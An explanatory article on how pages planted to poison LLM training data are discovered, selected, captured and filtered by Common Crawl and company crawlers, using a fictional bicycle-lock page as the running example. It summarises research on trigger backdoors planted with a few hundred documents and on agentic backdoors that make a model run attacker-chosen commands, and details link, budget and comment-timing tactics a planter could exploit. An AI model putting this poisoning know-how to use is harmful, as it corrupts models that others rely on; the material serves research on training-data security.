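# How planted web pages are found and captured by the crawlers that gather AI training data

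## From a new web page to a training corpus

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text by predicting it. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training, they process trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), most of which come from the public web. Programs called crawlers fetch and store web pages automatically, without anyone choosing each page, and collect the addresses of more pages to fetch. Developers then clean the stored pages and train on what remains.

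Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can try to get text into a future model's training data. Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by placing chosen content in its training data. A planted page is a page, or text added to someone else's page, that someone puts online for this purpose. A crawler has to discover the page, select it from billions of others, and fetch and store it, and the text then has to get through cleaning. If any of these steps fails, the page has no effect through pretraining.

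### The steps, with one page as the example

Suppose the maker of a fictional bicycle lock registers a new domain and publishes a page praising the lock, hoping that next year's chatbots will recommend it. Publishing the page is the only step the maker fully controls. The server will now send the page to anyone who requests it, but no one has requested it yet.

A crawler discovers a page by finding its address, which may appear in a link on a page it has already fetched or in a sitemap, a file in which a site lists its own pages for crawlers. The page's maker can write a sitemap, but other people mostly control the links to the page, and the crawler's operator decides which links and sitemap listings the crawler follows.

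A large crawler finds more addresses than it can visit, so the next step is to select among them by rules the operator sets. Common Crawl, the nonprofit whose archive underlies most public training corpora, gives priority to sites close to the core of the web's link structure, which puts a week-old site at a disadvantage.

At the fetching step, the crawler requests the page from the server, and the site can try to refuse. Its owner can use a robots.txt file to ask particular crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary. A content delivery network (CDN) such as Cloudflare, which sits between a site and its visitors, can block them. Our lock maker will let every crawler in, but the owner of a forum where someone else plants text may not.

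Then the operator stores the response. Common Crawl writes it, including the HTML, to WARC files, which it treats as permanent. If the maker later changes or deletes the page, the stored copy stays the same. A page that a crawler has fetched and stored in its archive is called a captured page.

The people who build training corpora then decide how to process the captured pages. They first extract the text, removing menus and other boilerplate. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that it kept too much boilerplate and that a model did better when trained on text they extracted from the raw HTML themselves. The same captured page can therefore yield different text in different corpora.

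A pipeline then filters the pages. It usually identifies the language first, then applies rules of thumb about quality, then removes near-duplicates, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Some pipelines also use a classifier to score each document. The quality rules can be blunt. The filters for C4, an early corpus, dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark and every page that contained a curly bracket. If the lock maker had written in Danish, an English-only corpus would lose the page at the language check, however good the prose.

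Last, the developer decides how much of the surviving text to train on and in what proportions. Inclusion means that captured text is in the final training corpus.

A crawler can discover a page without capturing it, and a captured page may still be left out of a training corpus. Zhang and colleagues looked for the output of tools that people deploy against AI crawlers, some of which serve endless generated pages and others deliberately false text. They found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, a corpus built from Common Crawl.

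Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, divide the control of these steps among site owners, crawler operators and model developers, and treat inclusion as a chain of conditional probabilities. Applied to the lock page, the same reasoning gives:

P(inclusion) = P(discovery) × P(selection, given discovery) × P(capture, given selection) × P(survival of extraction and filtering, given capture) × P(use in training, given survival)

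Because the terms multiply, a very low value for any one of them makes the product very low. Text on a page that no crawler discovers has zero probability of reaching a training corpus, however well written it is.

### Common Crawl and the corpora built from it

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007 to give researchers web data they could not afford to collect themselves. Roughly once a month, its crawler, CCBot, gathers pages for a new archive, called a snapshot, which anyone can download for free. CCBot collected the February 2026 snapshot between the 6th and the 19th of that month. The snapshot holds 2.1 billion pages from 45.5 million hosts (a host is, roughly, one named web server), including 626 million pages at addresses CCBot had never visited before (Common Crawl, 2026).

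More than 80% of the tokens used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 came from a filtered version of Common Crawl's archive. A Mozilla Foundation study that Common Crawl cites found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

Developers rarely train on the raw archive. They use a corpus filtered from it, and four of these corpora come up repeatedly in research on poisoning. Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb at Hugging Face and also describe C4, which Google made in 2019. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, released a huge unfiltered pool of text, DCLM-Pool, and a much smaller filtered set, DCLM-Baseline. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents Dolma 3, the training data for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

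| Corpus | Common Crawl data behind it | Size in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | one snapshot, from 2019 | 160 billion |
| FineWeb, as of 2024 | 96 snapshots | 15 trillion |
| DCLM-Baseline | a pool of everything from before 2023 | 3.8 trillion |
| Dolma 3 Mix | 104 snapshots, up to the end of 2024 | 5.9 trillion, 76% of them from Common Crawl |

Each version of a corpus has a cutoff date. C4 was built from a single snapshot, so it cannot include pages published after that crawl. FineWeb has grown since 2024, and the one page that Zhang and colleagues found in it was captured in early 2025. The lock page is too late for the versions in the table. It can only appear in a new corpus, or a newer version of an old one, built from later snapshots.

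The Dolma 3 figures illustrate how much is discarded after capture. The process started with 252.6 billion documents. Filters, including one that kept only English, cut these to 38.8 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion of those, about one in eighty of the original total. The original total counts a page again each time a snapshot captured it, and removing exact copies alone eliminated 67% of the documents that had passed the filters, so one in eighty should not be read as the odds for a new page.

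Deduplication also affects how many copies of a planted page remain in the corpus. The FineWeb team removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, after finding that deduplicating all 96 together produced worse models. A page that Common Crawl captured in five snapshots can therefore appear in FineWeb five times. The Dolma 3 team compared documents across snapshots, which would usually leave only one of the five copies. In either corpus, deduplication would also remove most of a hundred near-identical pages from the same snapshot.

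### Crawlers that companies run for themselves

A page can reach a training corpus through an AI developer's own crawler as well as through Common Crawl. OpenAI runs GPTBot to collect material that may be used to train its models, and Anthropic runs ClaudeBot for the same purpose. Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* lists others, including ByteDance's Bytespider and Meta-ExternalAgent, which Meta probably uses to gather training data. A developer can also use both sources. The Allen Institute took its web pages from Common Crawl but used its own crawler, AI2Bot, to collect academic PDFs.

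AI companies' programs visit web pages for different purposes, so a visit does not necessarily mean that the page will enter a training corpus. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* sorts these programs into three categories. "AI Crawler" covers GPTBot and ClaudeBot. "AI Search" covers OAI-SearchBot and Claude-SearchBot, which collect pages so that a chatbot can find them when it searches the web. "AI Assistant" covers ChatGPT-User and Claude-User, which fetch a page because a user has just asked about something. A planted page can mislead a chatbot through search or a live visit, but in those cases the model receives the text while answering, not during pretraining.

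OpenAI says it may use the results of one crawl for both training and search if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. If only OAI-SearchBot appears in such a site's server logs, the owner therefore can't conclude that the page stayed out of the training data.

In *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, a Common Crawl guide for people who want their sites to show up in AI answers, Burns (2026) writes, "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model." This is nearly right about crawling in general but too strong about Common Crawl alone, because GPTBot may have fetched a page that CCBot did not. Researchers can look up any address in Common Crawl's public index, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training corpora.

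### Why the number of captured pages matters

For years researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model. Large models therefore looked fairly safe, because even one document in a thousand would mean almost four million documents in Dolma 3 Mix.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training models from scratch. They used four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into that text. They trained 72 models in total, including three repeats of each combination and some extra runs that varied the amount of clean data.

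The aim was to install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. The researchers chose a very simple behaviour, which was to produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document began with a short piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a run of random tokens. To measure success, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They took an increase of more than 50 as a sign that the output had visibly broken down.

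A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size broke down when the trigger appeared and otherwise wrote normally. By the end of training, the trigger raised their perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoor worked about as well in both, although the share was more than twenty times smaller in the largest. A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples in its training data.

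If the number of poisoned documents in a corpus, rather than their share of it, determines whether this kind of attack works, then the growth of the web and of training corpora does not dilute the attack, and it offers little protection that planted pages are a tiny fraction of a snapshot. Graf and colleagues calculate that a planter who wants n poisoned documents in a corpus needs about n/p attempts, where p is the probability that each attempt succeeds. For 250 documents, that means about 2,500 planted pages at a success rate of one in ten, and about 2.5 million at one in ten thousand. A low capture rate lowers p, so it is a measurable barrier to the attack.

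Anthropic, which took part in the study, makes a similar point in its summary. It argues that attackers were already limited less by the number of documents they needed than by the difficulty of getting any particular document into a training set. Souly and colleagues did not test that difficulty. They put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, bypassing crawlers and filters. The documents contained runs of random tokens, which quality filters are designed to remove.

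The figure of 250 documents is not universal either. The largest model in the study was trained on 260 billion tokens, and Dolma 3 Mix has about 23 times as many. Souly and colleagues also left open whether their backdoors would survive post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that some backdoors can. They tested a much harder behaviour, in which a model that operates a computer runs a command chosen by the attacker, and it took far more documents. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with about 500,000 poisoned documents produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 20% of test prompts, compared with 1.4% for 2,500 documents, though each result comes from a single run. The required count therefore seems to depend heavily on what the planter wants the model to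 do, and 250 is best read as the figure for an easy case.

The poisoned share of the corpus still matters for some aims. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied poison that makes a model worse at ordinary text in general, without a trigger. The damage grew approximately as a power of the poisoned fraction. Someone who wanted to do this kind of damage would need more poisoned pages as the corpus grew, and a few hundred captured pages would have almost no effect.

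### A new page, or new text on an old one

The lock maker has two ways to go about this, and they meet the crawler at different points.

No crawler knows the address of a new page on the maker's own site, so a crawler must first discover the page and then select it over pages that are far better linked. But the maker controls everything on the site and can leave the text in place until a crawler captures it.

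The alternative is to add the text to an existing page, for example as a comment under a popular cycling article. Graf and colleagues studied this method. Crawlers probably already have the article's address and may have captured the page several times, but copies made before the comment was posted don't contain it. For the comment to enter the archive, a crawler has to fetch the page again before a moderator removes the comment. Once the comment is archived, deleting it from the live page does not remove it from the stored copy.

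Crawlers return to pages they have already visited. About 1.5 billion of the pages in the February 2026 snapshot were at addresses that CCBot had visited in an earlier crawl. That total doesn't measure how soon CCBot returns to any one article, and a comment that may last only a few days could be gone by then.

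## How Common Crawl finds and selects addresses

Common Crawl draws up a list of addresses before each crawl begins, and CCBot spends two weeks working through that list rather than following links from page to page. Thompson (2024) argues in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* that the project is not a web crawler in the original sense, because it starts from a curated set of more than five billion addresses and fetches from that set until it has enough pages. The lock page's chances of being captured therefore depend mostly on how Common Crawl compiles the list.

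Much of the public detail comes from Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, who described the process in slides from February 2023 and in answers on the project's mailing list.

### Where the addresses come from

Common Crawl keeps the addresses it knows in a database called the CrawlDb. In early 2023 the CrawlDb held 25 billion addresses and cost about $40 a month to store. Fetching pages costs more than storing their addresses, so Common Crawl can keep far more addresses than it will ever visit.

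Before each crawl, Common Crawl adds new addresses from three sources. One is links on pages in the preceding crawl, which supplied about 4 billion addresses, according to Nagel (2023, *Common Crawl*). An average crawl at the time contained more than 500 billion links to over 25 billion different addresses, so Common Crawl took only a sample. Nagel told Hamilton (2022, *List of 1,000 websites*) that the sampling combines chance with link centrality, and that a higher-ranking site may contribute more pages.

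About 1.5 billion more addresses came from a small side crawl that runs just before the main one. It starts at the home pages of 40 million hosts and domains and follows links for nine rounds in one day. The last 4 billion came from 20 million sitemaps.

Those numbers date from when a snapshot held about 3 billion pages. The October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion, according to Common Crawl, so the inputs may have shrunk too. By 2025 the project was also adding links that contributors to its Web Languages initiative had collected, and asking native speakers to review them.

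Registering a domain does not put it on any of these lists. If nobody links to the lock page, CCBot has no obvious way to find it. Suppose a cycling magazine publishes an article in March that links to the lock page, and CCBot captures the article that month. Common Crawl has already drawn up the March list, so the link comes too late to get the lock page into that snapshot. The page becomes a candidate for April, if the sample includes it. The side crawl can be quicker. If the link is on the magazine's home page or a few clicks away when the side crawl runs, the lock page can enter the main crawl that follows. However, a site can use the "nofollow" tag to ask crawlers to ignore a link, and CCBot respects it. CCBot also can't read links on pages that a site has closed to it.

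A sitemap would help the lock maker less than one might expect. In *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, a mailing-list thread started by Behrendt (2022), Greg Lindahl, now Common Crawl's chief technology officer, wrote that Nagel sampled sitemaps only for "important" domains. According to Nagel's slides from a year later, Common Crawl always samples sitemaps for top-ranking domains and sometimes for lower-ranking ones. Nagel wrote in the 2022 thread that about 12 million domains supplied addresses through sitemaps, while CCBot crawled more than 30 million domains. Many sites have no sitemap, and those that do may not keep it up to date. A single sitemap index can also list up to 2.5 billion addresses, which is another reason to sample.

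CCBot takes links in whatever form it finds them. According to Search Engine Journal's *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI*, Suganthan Mohanadasan, who co-founded a search-marketing agency, found one of his own articles in the archive under an address with a newsletter's tracking code still attached. CCBot had reached the article through a newsletter link rather than by browsing the site.

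The CrawlDb is private and contains addresses that CCBot has never tried to fetch, as Nagel explained to Stegrell (2023) in *Mixture of questions*. If a planted page is missing from the public index, an outsider usually can't tell whether Common Crawl never discovered the address or knew it but did not select it. Researchers who measure capture from outside will therefore mostly measure discovery and selection together.

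### From the CrawlDb to the fetch list

For each crawl, Common Crawl selects a fetch list from the CrawlDb, a procedure Nagel described in reply to Thrush (2022), *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. The same CrawlDb would always produce the same list. The randomness comes earlier, when Common Crawl samples the addresses that go into the database.

The crawling software, an adapted version of the open-source program Apache Nutch, first calculates a "generator score" for each address:

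generator score = page score + an amount for each day since the last fetch − an amount for each day since a crawl last saw the address − penalties

The daily amounts are small, and Nagel did not give their values. An address that CCBot has never fetched gets a larger bonus. The penalties apply when an earlier visit found the page missing or unchanged.

The software then drops every address that scores below a threshold and sorts the rest by score within each host and domain. Once a host or domain reaches its limit, the software skips the remaining addresses there.

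Common Crawl bases the page score on links. It ranks whole domains, then projects the domain scores onto individual pages using either a count of incoming links or OPIC, an algorithm that passes importance from page to page along links. A few pages score high enough to get into almost every crawl. The lock page scores low but gets the bonus for addresses that CCBot has never fetched. If the magazine deletes the article that links to the page, Common Crawl starts subtracting points for each day it doesn't see the address, and it removes the address after 13 months without seeing it.

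CCBot can capture a new comment under an existing article only when it returns to that article. In *Measuring Crawled Coverage of a Website in Common Crawl*, Common Crawl (2026) explains that the crawler estimates how fast each page changes and visits slow-changing pages less and less often. It may therefore take a long time to return to an article that has not changed for years, even if someone has just added a comment. The crawler spends the time saved on pages that change often and on newly discovered pages, which helps the lock page.

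In early 2023 the fetch list had 4 billion addresses on 45 million domains. Common Crawl divided it into 100 segments and fetched them one after another over 14 days. CCBot fetched about 3 billion addresses on 35 million domains and got nothing from the other roughly ten million domains. Some servers returned errors or redirects, some sites refused CCBot in robots.txt, and some connections failed. Common Crawl also lost pages when the cheap cloud machines running the crawler broke down.

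The outline of the process has changed little since. The crawl announced in Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) again had 100 segments and took 14 days. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, published in July 2026, three of the project's engineers, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), named host budgets, centrality thresholds and deletion cutoffs as the settings that drive the choice of addresses. They also fitted a statistical model to the crawls of 2020 to 2025, in which about 40% of domains formed a persistent core that every crawl captured, while the others came and went. A new domain would begin outside the core. The engineers acknowledge that the model is crude, because it treats all domains outside the core as alike and does not quite fit the data.

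### Harmonic centrality, with a worked example

Common Crawl ranks domains by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a domain is to all the others. It calculates this from a web graph, where each domain is a point and each link from one domain to another is an arrow. In 2023 the project built each graph from three monthly crawls and used it to guide the next three crawls. The graph for May to July 2026 has 118.0 million domains and 2.8 billion links between them, according to Common Crawl.

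Let d(u,v) be the smallest number of links that lead from site u to site v. The harmonic centrality of v is then

H(v) = Σ 1/d(u,v), summed over every other site u.

A site that links directly to v adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds 1/2, a site three links away adds 1/3, and a site with no path to v adds nothing.

In a hypothetical web of five established sites, a newspaper exchanges links with an encyclopedia, a ministry and a cycling magazine, and the magazine also exchanges links with a cycling club. The lock site joins as the sixth. The table gives the distance from each established site to the lock site, depending on which sites link to it.

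| Who links to the lock site | Newspaper | Encyclopedia | Ministry | Magazine | Club | H(lock site) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | no path | no path | no path | no path | no path | 0 |
| the club | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.33 |
| the newspaper | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 2.83 |

The first link accounts for most of the effect because it connects the lock site to every site that can reach the linking site. A link from the newspaper has a larger effect than one from the club because the newspaper is closer to other sites.

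The standard definition counts paths that lead to the site, but Common Crawl's own explanations reverse the direction. On its statistics page, Common Crawl writes the distance as d(v,u), from the site outward, and *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026) describes a central domain as one that can reach many others in few hops. If paths were counted outward, the lock maker could earn a high score just by linking to Wikipedia. The standard definition also fits Nagel's spam rules, which target low-ranking domains with too many outgoing links. Such domains would be hard to find if outgoing links raised a domain's rank.

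The lock maker could beat the newspaper's link by setting up a few fake sites, each adding 1 to the score, in a web of six sites, but the real graph is much too large for that. In the graph for May to July 2026, 30.0 million domains form a component in which every domain can reach every other by following links. If one of them links to the lock site, all 30 million have a path to it. Even if we count them all as ten links away, which is deliberately pessimistic, the lock site scores 3 million.

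Suppose the lock site has no such link, but 5,000 spam sites link to it and it links back to them. Its score is 5,000, one six-hundredth of its score with the link. Adding links among the spam sites doesn't raise its score, because each site is already at the minimum distance from it. If the lock site also had the link from the large component, the 5,000 spam sites would raise its score by less than 0.2%.

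The same spam sites would do far better under PageRank, the measure on which Google's founders built their search engine. A site's PageRank is a sum over the sites that link to it, where each contributes its own PageRank divided by the number of its outgoing links. In the usual version, sites pass on only 85% of their PageRank in this way, and every site also receives a small fixed amount b, equal to 15% of the average. Let x be the PageRank of the lock site and y that of each spam site, and let the spam sites link to nothing else. Then

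x = b + 0.85 × 5,000 × y

y = b + 0.85 × x / 5,000

and x comes out at about 15,300b, or roughly 2,300 times the average PageRank. The 5,000 sites feed the lock site, which feeds them in return. Harmonic centrality has no such feedback, because a site counts only for its distance, whatever its own score.

Common Crawl's claim that harmonic centrality is harder to manipulate than PageRank therefore holds for this kind of link farm. The claim doesn't cover a single good link that the maker has bought or asked for. Burns notes that one link from a site deep in the web's core could raise a domain's score more than dozens from isolated sites, and the score doesn't depend on why the link is there.

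Nagel compared the ranking with other public site rankings and felt unable to call it better or worse overall. The others publish only their top million sites, but Common Crawl needs ranks for many more.

### The spam cluster of October 2017

From 2013, Common Crawl relied on lists of addresses donated by the search engine blekko, partly to keep spam out of its crawls. In May 2017 it released the first web graph of its own and described the new page ranking as having "less influence from spam" (Common Crawl, 2017).

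Five months later, CCBot encountered a spam cluster. According to Nagel, it captured 56 million pages, 1.5% of that crawl, from 70,000 of the cluster's domains. Common Crawl knew from links that the cluster had at least 320,000 domains, with a total of 2.5 billion subdomains.

The cluster may also have enlarged the web graph. The graph for February to April 2017 had 385 million hosts, and the one for August to October had 5.1 billion, so many that Common Crawl did not calculate PageRank for it. Common Crawl did not explain the growth in its announcement, but the 2.5 billion spam subdomains would account for about half of the hosts in the later graph.

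This counts against the claim of spam resistance, though it doesn't refute the mathematics. A low centrality score reduces the number of pages that CCBot takes from a domain, but not to zero. The spammers offset their low rank by using many domains. Their 56 million pages were spread across 70,000 domains, an average of 800 each, which is unremarkable for a single site. A defence that lets through 56 million pages offers no protection against someone who wants to get 250 documents, the number in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, into an archive. Those documents would still have to pass later filtering.

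Common Crawl worried instead about the resources that crawling uses. CCBot has to look up every new subdomain's server and fetch its robots.txt file before it can request a page, so a cluster with billions of subdomains wastes enormous effort. Nagel accepts in the slides that "spam is part of the web" and that some of it will end up in the data. Common Crawl limited the number of subdomains that CCBot crawls per domain and tried to detect and block the worst clusters.

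Spam clusters appear and vanish so quickly that there is almost no training data for detecting them. Nagel found that simple rules worked. A domain is suspicious if it ranks low but has too many outgoing links or subdomains. One version multiplies a domain's rank by its number of known subdomains, and a larger product is more suspicious. In the graph for summer 2021, the domain 6suqmv2.site ranked about 33.8 millionth and had 993,576 subdomains. The blogging platform wordpress.com had 5.9 million subdomains but ranked 18th, so its product was over 300,000 times smaller. Once the rules identify part of a cluster, Common Crawl can find the rest by looking for the group of sites that all link to one another.

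By 2022 the lowest-ranking domains were limited to six subdomains each. In 2017 that limit would have cut the cluster from 2.5 billion potential hosts to fewer than 2 million and avoided most of the lookups. It might not have reduced the number of captured pages much, because the cluster's 800 pages per domain were below even the lowest page limit of 2022. Reducing that number requires detecting and blocking spam, and Nagel did not report how much spam the detection rules catch. The rules are also designed to find large clusters, so they would miss a single site with ten pages and no subdomains, like the lock maker's.

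### Domain budgets

Common Crawl uses each domain's rank to set its domain budget, the maximum number of addresses that CCBot may take from it in one crawl. Nagel gave these limits for 2022:

| Limit in one crawl | Top domains | Domains ranked below 64 million, or never seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses per domain | 35 million | 1,000 |
| Addresses per host | 150,000 | 800 |
| Subdomains | 500,000 | 6 |

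The limits between the two groups follow a logarithmic scale. Paris and colleagues confirm that budgets still exist in 2026 but do not give amounts.

Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's director, told Allison (2025, *CC as % of the web?*) that the crawler sorts the addresses it has discovered and tries to select some of the best. Skrenta would like to crawl more, but says that naive attempts to crawl aggressively easily end in "endless pools of unhelpful content".

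The budget lets a newly registered domain contribute up to a thousand pages per crawl, and the lock site has only ten. The harder steps for the site are being discovered and meeting the score threshold. The budget would limit someone who put 100,000 generated pages on one new domain, since CCBot would take at most 1% of them in a crawl. Spreading the pages over more domains gets around the limit, as the 2017 cluster showed, but then CCBot has to discover each domain.

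A new domain also has to wait for a better rank, because Common Crawl can rank it only after it appears in a web graph. Under the 2023 schedule of one graph for every three crawls, that could take months. Common Crawl now publishes a graph every month, each covering the latest three crawls, which may shorten the wait.

If the maker starts a free blog on wordpress.com instead, the blog shares the platform's large budget with millions of others, because Common Crawl treats wordpress.com as one domain and each blog as a subdomain. If wordpress.com had the full top allowance, CCBot could visit 500,000 of its 5.9 million subdomains in a crawl, or about one in twelve. The 35 million addresses would average about six per blog, but addresses with higher scores go first, so a blog that nobody links to is near the back of the queue.

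Because of the limit per host, a page on a famous domain may not be captured, especially if the platform keeps everything on one host. A forum with ten million threads on a single host can have at most 150,000 addresses in a crawl, however central it is. YouTube is an extreme case. Nagel told Behrendt in 2022 that Common Crawl took a few hundred thousand of its pages, "a ridiculously small fraction" of the site.

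### What CCBot fetches and stores

CCBot waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host, and longer if the server responds with errors. Nagel says the need for politeness largely determined the crawler's design. At one request every five seconds, CCBot can request at most about 242,000 pages from one host in 14 days, which is more than the top limit of 150,000, and the delay makes no difference to a site with ten pages.

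Location has some effect on what CCBot captures. As of 2023 it ran from a data centre in Northern Virginia, and its requests listed American English as the preferred language. A site in several languages may respond with its English version, and sites hosted nearby have an advantage because their pages load faster. CCBot needed about 0.65 seconds to fetch 100 KiB from an address ending in .us, and 1.8 seconds from one ending in .cn. These factors may partly explain why English is so common in the archive. Burns puts English at about 41% of a mid-2026 crawl.

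The main archive contains only successful responses. Common Crawl stores error messages and redirects separately, and CCBot does not download the images on a page. Common Crawl also marks duplicate pages in the CrawlDb by comparing signatures of their content.

A bigger obstacle for many modern sites is that CCBot does not run JavaScript, the code a site can use to assemble a page in the visitor's browser. If the lock page's text appears only after the code has run, CCBot stores the page without that text. The index lists this as a capture, but it is useless to the planter. The archive contains propaganda pages with no text. Comments that a site loads by JavaScript are also missing from the stored copy. Thompson sees an advantage in this, since leaving out text that scripts generate may tilt the archive towards text that people wrote.

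CCBot also cuts off long files. Until March 2025 it kept the first 1 MiB of each, and since then it has kept the first 5 MiB. Neither limit affects an ordinary page, since the average .com page was about 153 KiB in Nagel's figures. The old limit could remove the end of a very long comment thread, along with anything planted there. It did more harm to PDF files, which become unreadable without their final part. Thompson found that the limit had ruined over a quarter of the PDFs fetched, though PDFs made up less than 1% of successful fetches.

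### The news crawler

A monthly schedule is too slow for news, so Common Crawl has run a separate news crawler since 2016. It follows news feeds and sitemaps and uses different software, StormCrawler, which can fetch a new link without waiting for the next batch. Common Crawl releases the results continuously.

An article on a site that the news crawler follows can therefore enter an archive soon after publication, without waiting for a place on a monthly fetch list. But that archive is separate from the monthly snapshots behind FineWeb and Dolma 3, so the article can reach those corpora only through the main crawl, like any other page. If a developer added the news archive to a training corpus, articles could reach that corpus sooner, but only from sites on the news crawler's list.

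### Common Crawl's advice to site owners

In June 2026 Common Crawl turned some of this into advice in Burns's guide, *The AI Visibility Audit*. Its five checks take about 90 minutes with free tools. According to a search consultant's summary, *How to Run an AI Visibility Audit*, the site's owner checks whether CCBot can reach the site, how many of its pages are in the public index, and how high its harmonic centrality is. The owner then checks whether the site has structured data, meaning labels that identify things like products and authors for machines, and whether the text is in the page's raw HTML.

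Four of the checks correspond to steps that Nagel and Thompson describe. The exception is structured data. Nagel's account of the selection process does not mention it, so it probably does not help a page get into the archive, though it may help a machine interpret the page. An owner can usually fix problems with access and raw HTML in an afternoon. Centrality depends on links from other people's sites, and the consultant's summary recommends earning mentions from local news sites, universities and trade associations.

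Mohanadasan built a tool that automates the checks and tried it on a personal site. CCBot had captured two of the site's pages in the August 2025 crawl and 55 in the July 2026 crawl. The site's sitemap listed 97 pages, far fewer than even the lowest domain budget allows, but only 42 of them were in the July snapshot. This is one small site, and the missing pages may well be in earlier snapshots, since CCBot returns less often to pages that do not change. One of Mohanadasan's articles was in just one of the latest twelve crawls, which would be enough to make it a candidate for a corpus that draws on all twelve.

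## What share of pages each Common Crawl snapshot captures

The share of the web that a Common Crawl snapshot captures can't be calculated, because Common Crawl counts the pages in each snapshot but nobody can count the ones it left out. When Allison asked in 2025 what share of the open web the archive covers, Thompson answered "0%, to quite a few decimal places", because servers generate so many pages on request that the web has no fixed size. Lindahl gave Behrendt a similar answer in 2022 and added that an attempt to measure how well the search engine blekko chose its pages had failed.

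The lock page is more likely to be captured than Thompson's answer implies. It has one fixed address, and Common Crawl selects from the addresses it has found, not from every page a server could generate. The published counts allow a rough estimate of the page's chances, but the estimate depends heavily on which group of addresses the page is counted in.

### Recent snapshots

When Common Crawl announces a snapshot, it reports the number of pages, the number of hosts they came from, and the number of addresses that CCBot had not visited in any earlier crawl ("new addresses" in the table). The table begins with the crawl that Vaughan (2025) announced in *July 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*.

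| Snapshot | Pages | Hosts | New addresses | New addresses as a share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2.42 billion | 47.6 million | 763 million | 32% |
| November 2025 | 2.29 billion | 45.2 million | 636 million | 28% |
| December 2025 | 2.16 billion | 46 million | 783 million | 36% |
| February 2026 | 2.1 billion | 45.5 million | 626 million | 30% |
| April 2026 | 2.19 billion | 43.2 million | 661 million | 30% |
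| May 2026 | 2.16 billion | 41.4 million | 668 million | 31% |
| June 2026 | 2.10 billion | 40.8 million | 479 million | 23% |
| July 2026 | 2.14 billion | 40.5 million | 603 million | 28% |
| August 2026 | 2.14 billion | 40.2 million | 700 million | 33% |

The snapshots for September and October 2026 hold 2.17 billion and 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl, so the total has hardly changed since April. The number of new addresses varies much more, from the 783 million reported in *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Vaughan and Nagel, 2025) to the 479 million reported in *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Foppiano, Paris and Çelikkanat, 2026). At the average rate in the table, CCBot visits nearly 8 billion new addresses a year.

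A new address may belong to a ten-year-old page that CCBot had never reached, or to a page it had already captured, with a newsletter's tracking code added to the address. Because of the second case, counts of new addresses overstate how many pages are entering the archive for the first time.

Between December 2025 and August 2026, the number of hosts in a snapshot fell by 13%, while the number of pages fell by only 1%. Most of the fall in hosts came in the spring. *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Foppiano, Vaughan and Dalhuijsen, 2026) gave 45.5 million hosts, *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) gave 43.2 million, and *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Vaughan, 2026) gave 41.4 million. None of these announcements explains the decline. More sites may be blocking CCBot, or Common Crawl may have changed how it picks addresses.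 CCBot captured about 53 pages per host in August, up from 47 in December, but this increase doesn't help a site that has yet to be captured.

The share of hosts in Common Crawl's web graph from which CCBot captured pages rose from 10% in July 2025 to 17% a year later, but only because the number of hosts in the graph halved, from 481.6 million to 240.4 million. The 2026 percentage uses the host count in Common Crawl's *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). A few spam clusters can add or remove hundreds of millions of subdomains, so the rise is not evidence that an ordinary site's chances of being captured improved.

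### From the share of new addresses to the chance of capture

Ostendorff, Stewart and Çelikkanat (2025), in *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, reported 636 million new addresses among 2.29 billion pages, or 28%. This does not mean that a new page had a 28% chance of capture. The 28% is the chance that a page picked at random from the snapshot was at a new address. The lock maker wants to know the reverse, the chance that CCBot captures a page given that its address is new:

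P(captured, given new) = new addresses captured / all new addresses that CCBot could have captured

The announcements give the number of pages captured but not the number available to capture. CCBot captured 668 million new addresses in May 2026. If it had 2 billion new addresses to choose from, each had a 33% chance of capture on average. With 20 billion the chance was 3.3%, and with 200 billion it was 0.33%. New addresses would make up 31% of the snapshot in all three cases, so that percentage can't be used to estimate the chance of capture.

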